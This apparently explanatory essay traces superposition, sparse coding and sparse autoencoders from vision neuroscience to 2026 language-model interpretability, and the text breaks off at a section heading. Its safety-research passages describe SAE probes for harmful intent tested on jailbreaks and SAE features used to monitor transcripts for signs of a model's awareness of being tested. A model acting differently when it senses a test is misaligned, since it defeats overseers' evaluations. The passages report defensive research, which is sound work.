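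A network with two features and one dimension gives a simple example of superposition. It stores the first feature as a positive number and the second as a negative one, so W = [1, −1] and h = x₁ − x₂. The outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only the first feature is active, with a value of 0.8, then h is 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0. If only the second is active, with a value of 0.6, then h is −0.6 and the outputs are 0 and 0.6. Both results are correct because the active feature's interference pushes the other output below zero, which the ReLU sets to zero. But if both features are active with these values, h is 0.2 and the outputs are 0.2 and 0, so both are wrong.

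Sharing a dimension therefore helps when the two features rarely occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works out the error for features that are either 0 or 1 and are active independently with probability *p*. Storing one feature and always outputting 0 for the other gives an average error of *p*. Sharing the dimension gives 2p², because both outputs are wrong whenever both features are active. Sharing is better when *p* is below one half, and at 5% its error is a tenth as large. A purely linear readout could not gain from this, since it explains only half of each feature's variance however rare the features are. A poor score from a linear probe therefore doesn't prove that a feature is absent.

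The networks in these experiments tended to switch abruptly between ignoring a feature, having it share a dimension and giving it its own. When Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 30 dimensions on 400 equally important features, many features took up simple fractions of a dimension, such as a half (opposite pairs), two thirds (triangles) or two fifths (pentagons). They suspect that at least some of this geometry is peculiar to the toy model. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results, so the toy model's behaviour is well established, but this doesn't show how far it carries over to large networks.

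The *m* numbers in this first model have no nonlinearity of their own, so they are more like entries in the residual stream than like neurons. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues trained another network to compute the absolute values of 100 sparse inputs with 40 hidden ReLU units. Computing one absolute value exactly takes two units, one for positive inputs and one for negative, so a network without superposition could handle only 20. With sufficiently sparse inputs, the trained network handled more inputs than it had neurons, and many neurons became polysemantic. The most important features tended to keep dedicated neurons. Many of the other neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for a few more. Such a neuron seems to respond to only one feature if a researcher checks only its strongest activations, a practice that also misled researchers studying BERT's neurons.

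### Compressed sensing

Mathematicians had already studied how to recover many numbers from few measurements. In general, nobody can reconstruct 10,000 numbers from a few hundred weighted sums of them, but compressed sensing studies when this is possible because most of the numbers are zero. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual condition for random weights. If at most *k* of *n* features are active at once, the number of measurements needed grows in proportion to k ln(n/k). With 10,000 features and 10 active, k ln(n/k) is about 69, so a few hundred dimensions could plausibly hold all the features.

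Compressed sensing algorithms typically search for the sparsest list consistent with the measurements. A single network layer cannot run such a search, so Elhage and colleagues treat the compressed sensing results as an upper limit on how much superposition a network can manage. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that reads back every possible combination of *k* active features needs a layer whose width grows roughly with the square of *k*, whereas the search algorithms need a width that grows roughly in proportion to *k*. In some families of tasks, computing new features also takes far more width than storing the results.

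### Adding dimensions and saving them

Nonlinear mixed selectivity and superposition address opposite problems. The monkeys' task had three variables, and the prefrontal cortex has a great many cells. Mixing spread the variables over more dimensions so that a simple readout could act on their combinations. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes a case with far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features. The prefrontal experiment did not test for that arrangement, so it is not evidence of superposition in monkeys.

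The type of mixing also differs. In the first toy model, each hidden number is a weighted sum of features, so this is linear mixed selectivity. Fusi and colleagues regard linear mixing as useless for exclusive-or, because it adds no dimensions. The purpose of superposition is instead to fit the features into a smaller space, and a nonlinearity afterwards filters out the interference.

The contrast between mixed selectivity and superposition depends on what counts as a feature. A cell that fires only for picture A during recall looks mixed to an experimenter whose variables are "picture" and "task", but an interpretability researcher might consider it a clean detector for one feature, "picture A during recall". If a brain represented a very large number of such combinations, it could have too few cells to give each its own and have to overlap them, so both kinds of mixing could occur in one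 population. The absolute-value network already does some of both, since its neurons compute a nonlinear function for more features than there are neurons.

Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is familiar to neuroscientists. They describe superposition as closely related to distributed and population codes, in which many neurons jointly represent each item. Their example is a set of sixteen stimuli, four shapes in each of four colours. A local code needs sixteen neurons, one for each stimulus. A population could instead use four shape neurons and four colour neurons, or give each stimulus its own pattern across just four on-off neurons. People call both of these "distributed", but the first only splits stimuli into independent features, while the second packs in more items than there are neurons. A code can therefore be fully distributed, with every neuron involved in every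 stimulus, and still contain no superposition.

Elhage and colleagues also point to how often features occur together, which they think the neuroscience literature treats as less central. A brain area can tolerate extreme overlap if it represents only one item at a time, but not if it has to represent all its items at once. They also discuss an idea from neuroscience that is much closer to superposition than prefrontal mixing is. Some neuroscientists propose that brain areas compress their signals to send them along a limited number of long-distance fibres, then expand them on arrival. Because the absolute-value network can compute directly on compressed signals, Elhage and colleagues suggest that the receiving area might not need to expand them fully.

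Recent papers tend to conflate mixed selectivity and superposition. Liu, Issa and colleagues write that superposition typically gives rise to "mixed selectivity, or polysemanticity", treating the two terms as equivalent. That is reasonable for the linear mixing in their equations, but not for the prefrontal result, where the useful part of the mixing was nonlinear. Shi and colleagues adopt a stricter definition, under which features are in superposition only if their directions overlap and a single decoder can recover each of them to a stated accuracy. Finding neurons that respond to several things does not establish either condition.

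### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can be polysemantic even without a shortage of neurons. In the simplest case, the feature directions are rotated relative to the neuron axes. Suppose two neurons represent two features, where one feature raises both neurons' activity equally and the other raises the first neuron's activity and lowers the second's by the same amount. Each neuron responds to both features, but the feature directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere. A method that returns no more directions than there are neurons could recover both features perfectly if it found the right two directions.

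Neurons can also become polysemantic by accident during training. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarises work by Lecomte and colleagues, who found that random starting weights can align two features with one neuron, and that training then reinforces the overlap even when the network has enough room to separate them. If that is common, some polysemantic neurons may be avoidable with little loss of performance. In a comment published with the toy-model paper, Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer described a way to initialise and train small networks so that their neurons respond to single features, apparently without a loss of performance in some cases.

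*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) proposes that a network assigns each feature a set of neurons, much like a code word, and that these sets overlap. The overlaps appear even when there are fewer features than neurons, so polysemantic neurons in these networks don't imply that there are too few neurons to give each feature its own.

The computation may also require mixed selectivity, as it does for the multiplying neuron in the exclusive-or example. Sometimes a neuron only seems mixed because the researcher has missed the single property it tracks. For example, a neuron that tracked whether goods count as luxuries for tax purposes would respond to yachts, perfume and fur coats, which could seem unrelated to a researcher who had not considered tax.

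Rotating the axes can separate the features in the first case, but no rotation can separate features that outnumber the dimensions. To find out which case applies, a researcher has to know the directions of the features. In a trained network, these have to be estimated from the activations, and sparse autoencoders are designed to do this.

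## From sparse coding in vision to sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders descend from a model of the visual cortex. Hubel and Wiesel had shown that a simple cell responds to a strip of light or dark at one angle in one small part of the scene, but they could not tell from their recordings why the brain has such cells. In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field suggested that simple cells form a vocabulary that can describe any natural scene using only a few items at a time.

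### A dictionary learned from photographs

Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), treated a small patch of an image, I, as a sum of basic patterns φ, each multiplied by a coefficient a:

I = a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + a₃φ₃ + …

The set of patterns is the dictionary. Olshausen and Field conjectured that a few patterns out of a large set are enough to describe any one natural image. They searched for a dictionary with this property by minimising

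E = Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term is the squared difference between the patch and its reconstruction, summed over all the pixels. The second is the sparsity penalty, where S is a function such as |x| or log(1 + x²), σ is a scaling constant, and λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. The penalty is lower when activity is concentrated in a few coefficients than when it is spread out. With S(x) = |x| and σ = 1, S sums to 7 for coefficients of 3 and 4, but to 5 for coefficients of 5 and 0, which form a vector of the same length.

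Nobody knows the coefficients or the patterns in advance, so the algorithm alternates between them. With the dictionary fixed, it finds the best coefficients for one patch by letting each of them change over time:

daᵢ/dt = bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼaⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(aᵢ/σ)

Here bᵢ measures how well pattern i matches the patch, and Cᵢⱼ measures how much patterns i and j overlap. A coefficient grows if its pattern matches the patch, and shrinks if other active patterns already account for the same pixels. The last term pulls it towards zero. Once the coefficients for 100 patches have settled, the algorithm adjusts every pattern slightly to reduce the remaining error, then starts on the next patches. Olshausen and Field began with random patterns and reached a stable dictionary after about 4,000 adjustments.

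They learned a dictionary of 192 patterns from patches of 16 by 16 pixels, taken from ten photographs of the American northwest. Almost every learned pattern occupied a small part of the patch, had stripes at a particular angle, and picked out a limited range of stripe widths. Simple cells have all three properties, and earlier learning algorithms had not produced a full set of patterns with them. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, gives patterns that spread over the whole patch.

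Olshausen and Field also mapped each coefficient's response with single spots, as a physiologist would map a cell, and the resulting fields closely resembled the learned patterns. These patterns matched real cells well but not exactly. They were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about twice as long for simple cells. The experiment shows that accuracy and sparseness together are enough to produce fields of this kind, but not that the cortex acquires them this way. The model also does not explain direction selectivity or complex cells.

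### Why a large dictionary needs the penalty

The 1996 dictionary had fewer patterns than a patch had pixels, but the method also works for overcomplete dictionaries, which have more patterns than the input has dimensions. Olshausen and Field examined that case in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997).

With an overcomplete dictionary, reconstruction accuracy alone cannot determine the coefficients. Suppose the input is a pair of numbers and the dictionary has three entries, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The input (3, 4) equals 3A + 4B, 5C, 1.5A + 2B + 2.5C, and infinitely many other mixtures. The first term of E is the same for all of them because they all reconstruct the input exactly. The absolute-value penalty is 7, 5 and 6 for the three listed here, and 5C has the lowest penalty of all the exact mixtures.

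The inference equation reaches the same answer through competition. A's match to the input is 3, but A and C overlap by 0.6, so once C's coefficient reaches 5, it cancels A's drive (3 − 0.6 × 5 = 0). The same happens to B (4 − 0.8 × 5 = 0). A is therefore active for the input (3, 0) and silent for (3, 4), although both inputs have the same first number. Olshausen and Field pointed out that this kind of competition might explain the mild nonlinearities that physiologists find in simple cells.

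### How a sparse autoencoder works

In the vision model, each coefficient stands for a cell, and the dictionary explains the cell's receptive field. Interpretability researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to apply the same mathematics to the activity of a neural network's units, and they hope the dictionary will reveal the features that those units represent jointly. If the superposition hypothesis is right, an activation vector is a sum of a few feature directions from a very large set, as sparse coding assumes.

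An SAE is a small network with one hidden layer. Researchers run a language model on a large amount of text, collect the activation vectors x from one of its layers, and train the SAE to reproduce them. The encoder turns x into a list f of activations, one for each dictionary entry, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
x′ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a dictionary entry, meaning a direction in the language model's activation space. (Researchers also call the entries latents or features.) Training adjusts both matrices and both lists of constants to reduce

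L = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

These are the two terms of the 1996 objective, with the absolute value of f as the penalty. Since f is never negative, its absolute value is f itself. Researchers usually fix the length of each column of W_dec at 1. Otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the columns longer and the activations smaller, without making the code sparser.

Take the dictionary of A, B and C again. Suppose the encoder's weights are the same as the entries, its constants are −4, −4 and 0, the decoder has no constants, and λ is 0.1. For the input (3, 4):

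1. The encoder computes three totals: 3 − 4 = −1 for A, 4 − 4 = 0 for B, and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 = 5 for C.
2. The ReLU turns these into activations of 0, 0 and 5.
3. The decoder computes 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), a perfect reconstruction.
4. The loss is 0 for the error plus 0.1 × 5 for the penalty, or 0.5.

A researcher would then try to interpret C by reading the passages of text that activate it, just as earlier researchers did with neurons.

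The penalty in this loss grows with the size of each activation, so the SAE tends to make activations too small. Later designs avoid this. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each entry, sets activations below it to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged.

### The amortisation gap

Classical sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every input. An SAE replaces that search with a single pass through its encoder, which is much faster. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because the computation used in training is spread over all later inputs. However, the encoder's activations may differ from the best sparse code, and the difference in quality is called the amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is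 zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation vector.

The SAE in the example has a large gap. For the input (7, 0), the best code is 7A, with a loss of 0.7. The encoder gives A an activation of 3 and C an activation of 4.2, so the reconstruction is (5.52, 3.36) and the loss is about 14.2. Different weights would not solve the problem, because the encoder computes a weighted sum plus a constant for C before applying the ReLU. The point (3, 4) is a weighted average of (7, 0) and (0, 7), so C's total at (3, 4) is the same weighted average of its totals at those two points. If C's total is zero or below at both (7, 0) and (0, 7), where C should be inactive, it is also zero or below at (3, 4), where C should be active. Sparse coding avoids this because A, B and C compete, whereas the ReLU encoder computes each activation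 independently.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves a general version. The proof covers inputs that combine up to K of N features (K ≥ 2), compressed into M dimensions under conditions that let compressed sensing recover the features. An encoder made of one linear map and a nonlinearity cannot recover all such combinations, because the N values it computes before the nonlinearity are weighted sums of the same M numbers. Earlier work had shown that autoencoders can succeed on narrower sets of inputs, so the theorem does not mean that every SAE fails on activations in practice.

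Their experiments on artificial data suggest that the gap matters. The data had 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time, and they scored each method by how well its coefficients correlated with the true ones. When neither the features nor the coefficients were known in advance, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the SAE. The difference in scores was larger in a test with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

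The results on GPT-2 were less clear. O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries of 16,896 entries on a layer with 768 dimensions. They had GPT-4o describe 500 entries from each dictionary, then used the descriptions to predict which new passages would activate each entry. These predictions had a median score of about 0.6 for both the SAE and sparse coding, and 0.83 for a version with an extra hidden layer in its encoder. The team attributes the low sparse coding score to poorly tuned training and could not explain the 0.83.

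There is also an argument for keeping the encoder weak. Researchers at Anthropic worried that a stronger method might extract features the transformer does not use. Each part of a transformer reads its input through weighted sums, so the next layer may also be unable to use information that takes a long search to recover. O'Neill and colleagues consider a weak encoder too restrictive, since the activations come from many rounds of computation and might need a comparably complex encoder to untangle them.

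### Into safety research

In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI company Conjecture described a first test of SAEs on superposition. They generated fake activations from known feature directions, with twice as many features as dimensions, and trained an SAE on them. The SAE recovered the true directions almost completely, which slightly surprised the researchers. The method worked over a nearly tenfold range of sparsity penalty strengths, and with dictionaries up to eight times as large as the true number of features.

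On a small language model, the results looked different, and the Conjecture team could not tell whether they had found the true features. Several other researchers repeated the artificial-data experiment. *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models* names Trenton Bricken at Anthropic as one of them.

Sharkey also co-wrote *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), which applied the method to two small Pythia language models whose activation vectors had 512 and 1,024 dimensions. To rate a dictionary entry, the team had a language model read passages that activate the entry, write a description of it, and then use only that description to predict the entry's activations on other passages. The rating is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

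The first five entries of one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The entry that scored 0.55 was for the letter W and words beginning with it, while the one that scored −0.11 had a vague description about actions performed by a subject or object. In the early layers, dictionary entries scored far higher on average than the original 512 numbers, random directions or PCA components, but by the last layer they scored almost no higher.

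Later in 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, and examined a dictionary of 4,096 entries in detail. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to about 34 million entries. Some entries responded to the same idea in several languages and in images, and some seemed relevant to deception, bias and dangerous content. OpenAI researchers trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4 the same year.

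Some researchers hoped that a complete list of a model's features would eventually let them check safety properties directly, for example that a model would never lie. The list would have to be both correct and complete, and automated ratings cannot establish that it is either. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes an experiment in which SAEs on randomised models scored about as well as SAEs on trained ones in several settings. A high rating can therefore reflect structure that existed before training.

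### Different runs, different dictionaries

The Conjecture team had proposed checking whether two dictionaries agree as a test for real models, where the true features are unknown. They reasoned that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so two that agree have probably found the true features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran this kind of comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then matched each entry in one dictionary with an entry in the other, choosing the pairs to maximize overall similarity. An entry counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions). Two dictionaries of about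 32,000 entries for a small Pythia model shared 42% of their entries. Two dictionaries of 131,000 entries for the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the entries in any one dictionary had no counterpart in the other eight. Entries that appeared in more dictionaries tended to have better descriptions, but some of the unshared ones were easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A single training run therefore misses some interpretable features. Older SAEs with an absolute-value penalty agreed more across runs than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies had found over 90% agreement for them on GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries. The instability depends on the SAE's design and size, so the 30% figure does not apply to all SAEs.

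Dictionary size also changes what an SAE finds. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on one layer of the small GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 entries, and moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some entries improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions because they added information it had missed. For example, the 1,536-entry dictionary had an entry for the phrase "make sure" with no close match in the 768-entry dictionary. Other entries made the reconstructions worse because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already had.

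A larger dictionary may contain combinations of features as well as new ones, because the sparsity penalty rewards combining them. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six entries, with two active for each coloured shape. A larger SAE can use nine entries, one for each combination such as "blue square", so that only one is active at a time and the penalty is smaller. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the dictionary entries of the first. An entry for Albert Einstein broke down into parts including scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E.

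To test these breakdowns, the team gave a language model the descriptions of an entry's parts and asked it to pick the entry from five options. It was right 73% of the time. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the entries, so many entries may contain more than their listed parts. Even so, the results seem to conflict with the idea that SAEs find indivisible features. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

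A related problem is feature absorption. An entry for words starting with L may not activate on "lion" if another entry already covers that word, again because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active entry than for two. A researcher relying on the general entry would wrongly conclude that the network had not represented the first letter.

Hu and colleagues cite work from 2026 showing that the subspaces SAE features occupy are reproducible across runs even when the individual features are not. But results on artificial data look less encouraging than they did in 2022. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the known features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. Reconstruction error, which researchers can always measure, is therefore a poor guide to whether the features are right.

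### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more practical test. They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts from the activations in a layer of the chat model Gemma 2 9B. The obvious tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations. They compared it with probes that could use only a few SAE entries. They expected the SAE probes to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

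The unfamiliar prompts came from different datasets and included new jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question. The linear probe scored above 0.999 on these prompts, where 1 means it ranked every harmful prompt above every harmless one. A probe using a single SAE entry could not fit the training data. Probes using about 20 entries fitted it but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

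The SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the training data. One of the best dictionary entries for separating the two kinds of training prompt detected question marks, which led the team to realise that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They corrected this before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods without SAEs can be about as good at exposing such flaws.

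Smith and colleagues decided to make basic SAE research a lower priority because of the harmful-intent result, other teams' disappointing results, and known defects such as absorption. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the test was unfair. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not give better sparse probes, because the test measures whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few human concepts. Members of the DeepMind team replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that such a large gap suggests the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

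Marks's objection is reasonable for the sparse probes, but it does not apply to the ordinary linear probes that the team trained on the SAEs' full reconstructions, with no limit on the number of entries. On unfamiliar prompts, these probes scored 0.048 lower than probes on the original activations, or 0.039 lower after the extra chat training, so the SAEs had lost some of the relevant information.

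### How researchers use SAEs in 2026

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026) that most of the disagreement disappears if researchers separate two uses of SAEs. SAEs may be a poor choice for acting on a concept the researcher can already name, since labelled examples of it allow a more direct method, but they are more useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for.

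Evidence from the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues fits the first half of this argument. In one benchmark on controlling which language a Llama model answers in, adding a direction calculated from the original activations scored 84.5, while adding one built from SAE entries scored 42.3. The two methods intervened at different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole difference. Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn that an SAE feature can be useful for steering a model even if researchers are wrong about what it does inside the model.

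Anthropic still uses SAEs in safety work, mainly for discovery. According to its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), researchers typically start with a transcript of a model behaving worryingly and look for the SAE features active in it. Some of these features point to more general tendencies, such as signs of distress or of awareness of being tested. The researchers can then use those features to monitor other transcripts or trace the computation behind a behaviour.

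One practical difficulty with SAEs is that they produce a separate set of active features for every token, so a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of activations. Another is that many of the features concern syntax or particular words, which matter little for safety.

Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme averaged the residual stream over each whole turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. In one example, a chatbot said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it was 95, when the answer is 88. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the turn-averaged SAE concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged both methods on a set of turns, it preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description 77% of the time. Ordinary features were better for picking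 out a turn from a group of ten (95% against 74%), since they often contain exact phrases. Averaging loses detail that matters when looking for a single suspicious sentence.

### Back to the brain

Neuroscientists have also applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to data from living cells. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes a method called DUNL (Deconvolutional Unrolled Neural Learning), which a Harvard team published in *Neuron* in March 2025. Demba Ba's group had worked on related networks for several years before SAEs became popular for language models.

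DUNL addresses mixed selectivity over time. A dopamine neuron, for example, may respond both to how valuable a stimulus is and to how much it stands out. These responses overlap in one burst of spikes, and averaging many trials blurs them together. DUNL describes a neuron's expected firing as a sum of short response shapes, each placed at a particular moment and scaled by an amplitude. The shapes are the dictionary, and the moments and amplitudes are the sparse code. Because DUNL works on single trials and single neurons, it can estimate how strongly each component contributed in each trial, whereas PCA finds trends across the whole dataset.

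The encoder is also closer to classical sparse coding than a language-model SAE's encoder is. It is "unrolled", meaning that each layer carries out one step of an optimisation. It can therefore revise its code several times, and overlapping components can compete, without an open-ended search for each input.

The Harvard team used DUNL to split dopamine responses into value and salience, to detect events in thalamus cells while they stimulated an animal's whiskers, and to distinguish patterns in the olfactory cortex's responses to randomly timed puffs of odour. Because they control the stimulus in such experiments, they can compare the components with what they presented. In less controlled settings they face the same difficulty as AI researchers. A person still has to label the components, and Ba asks whether they are the true ones. He suggests that both fields study puzzles and games, whose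 rules narrow down the algorithms a brain or network could be using.

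## Whether the single neuron is the right unit for language models

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders because they had concluded that a language model's neurons, the hidden units of its MLP steps, were too entangled to interpret one by one. If that conclusion was wrong, the dictionaries these autoencoders learn are an unnecessary step, with the added drawback that they vary a lot from run to run. In 2026 several teams re-examined the neurons to test the conclusion.

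### The case against neurons

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, attribute researchers' move away from neurons to three observations. Neurons activate on many unrelated inputs, and descriptions of them fit poorly or change with the collection of text, as they did for BERT. Models also seem to represent a concept differently from layer to layer, which makes it hard to relate neurons across layers. Some computations, such as recalling a fact, appear to involve so many neurons that reading or editing any one would achieve little.

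By 2023, interpreting language models neuron by neuron looked hopeless. Researchers at Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", and built their first large dictionary in response. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the median neuron in the small model they studied scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Also in 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

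Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reports that a human rater gave dictionary entries much higher interpretability scores than neurons, without knowing which were which. In 2024, Julien Colin and colleagues ran three experiments on image classifiers, in which 560 participants found features that combine many neurons easier to interpret than single neurons. The gap was widest in the deepest layers.

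These studies measure how easily a person can spot what a unit's strongest inputs have in common, which is weak evidence about what the network computes. Random directions in BERT also looked meaningful to annotators, though there was no particular reason to expect BERT to use them.

### A circuit of 200 neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how many neurons a model needs for one task, and whether a dictionary could do the same task with fewer parts. Their method used no human judgement.

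The task was subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", a model should prefer "have" to "has", and the difference between its scores for the two words measures how strongly it does. Arora and colleagues picked a set of neurons as the candidate circuit, fixed all the others at their average activations, and measured how much of the preference survived:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

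Here m(M) is the whole model's preference, m(C) is the preference when only the circuit works normally, and m(∅) is the preference when every neuron is set to its average. If the three values are 4, 3.8 and 0, faithfulness is 0.95. The team then did the reverse, setting the circuit's neurons to their averages and leaving the others alone. The resulting score, called completeness, is close to 0 if the circuit contains everything that matters.

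To choose the neurons, they compared each sentence with a version whose subject had the opposite grammatical number ("The secretary near the cars"). They multiplied the change in each neuron's activation by the rate at which that activation affects the preference, and kept the neurons with the highest products.

Earlier comparisons found that neurons need much larger circuits than SAE features do. Arora and colleagues attribute the gap to two choices of method. First, earlier researchers used the MLP's output after its projection back down to the residual stream's width, where single entries have no nonlinearity of their own. Using the hidden activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, the earlier researchers estimated each unit's effect with a noisy method. Arora and colleagues used RelP instead, which holds the model's nonlinear steps fixed at their values for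 the current input and then needs only one gradient calculation.

With both changes, about 200 of the roughly 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, and did as well as SAE features. The team also traced how the model answers a question that requires working out which state a city is in and then naming that state's capital. Small sets of neurons carried the intermediate step, and changing them changed the answer.

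Agreement is an easy task with templated sentences, so the result doesn't show that every behaviour has a small circuit. But it removes one of the main reasons for preferring a dictionary. A dictionary also leaves an error term, the part of the activations it fails to reconstruct, which using the neurons themselves avoids.

### Cats, cars and the letter V

Cammarata, who helped study InceptionV1's curve detectors and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. The essay, which its subtitle calls a working hypothesis, argues that researchers, Cammarata included, misread the examples that convinced them that networks pack unrelated concepts together.

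One of these examples was the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats and cars. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports Cammarata's new reading that the neuron responds to a V shape cats and cars share. Olah and colleagues had looked for a common property in 2020 and decided there wasn't one. The obvious way to settle the disagreement is to draw plain V shapes at many angles and measure the neuron's response, as Cammarata's team did with curves.

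The other example was the car signal that InceptionV1 seems to spread over a group of dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah had interpreted this as storage, with later neurons recovering the car signal from the combination. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

Cammarata also retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, with architectural changes that engineers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, with one neuron for cars in general replacing several for particular kinds of car, whereas the superposition account would predict neurons that merge unrelated things.

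Cammarata explains the neurons that still look mixed by recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond during training to inputs related to those it already detects. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the trained neuron would find "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated, although each step was small. As with the tax-luxury neuron, the researcher is missing the link between the inputs, but here the link lies in the neuron's training history.

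The essay's best-known figure comes from Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Many recent models compute a neuron's activation by multiplying two weighted sums of the residual stream x, after passing the first, called the gate, through a smooth relative of the ReLU:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

When g · x is 3 and u · x is −2, the activation is about −5.7. When g · x is −6, the gate is almost shut and the activation is close to zero whatever u · x is. The neuron adds a × w to the stream, where a is the activation and w is a fixed vector, so a strongly negative activation pushes the model in the opposite direction from a positive one. Cammarata counts the two signs separately and calls them poles. In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained.

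Cammarata warns against relying too heavily on the number, since it depends on the threshold for counting weak activations. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, and whether those are one job or three is a matter of taste. Counting positive and negative poles separately also makes neurons look more specialized. A neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two clean poles, although a neuroscientist would say the cell had two jobs.

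Part of the superposition hypothesis would still hold even if every neuron had its own separate job. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, and they all write into a residual stream with 768 dimensions. At most 768 directions in that space can be at right angles to one another, so some of the neurons' contributions must overlap in the stream.

### Three tests on a Qwen model

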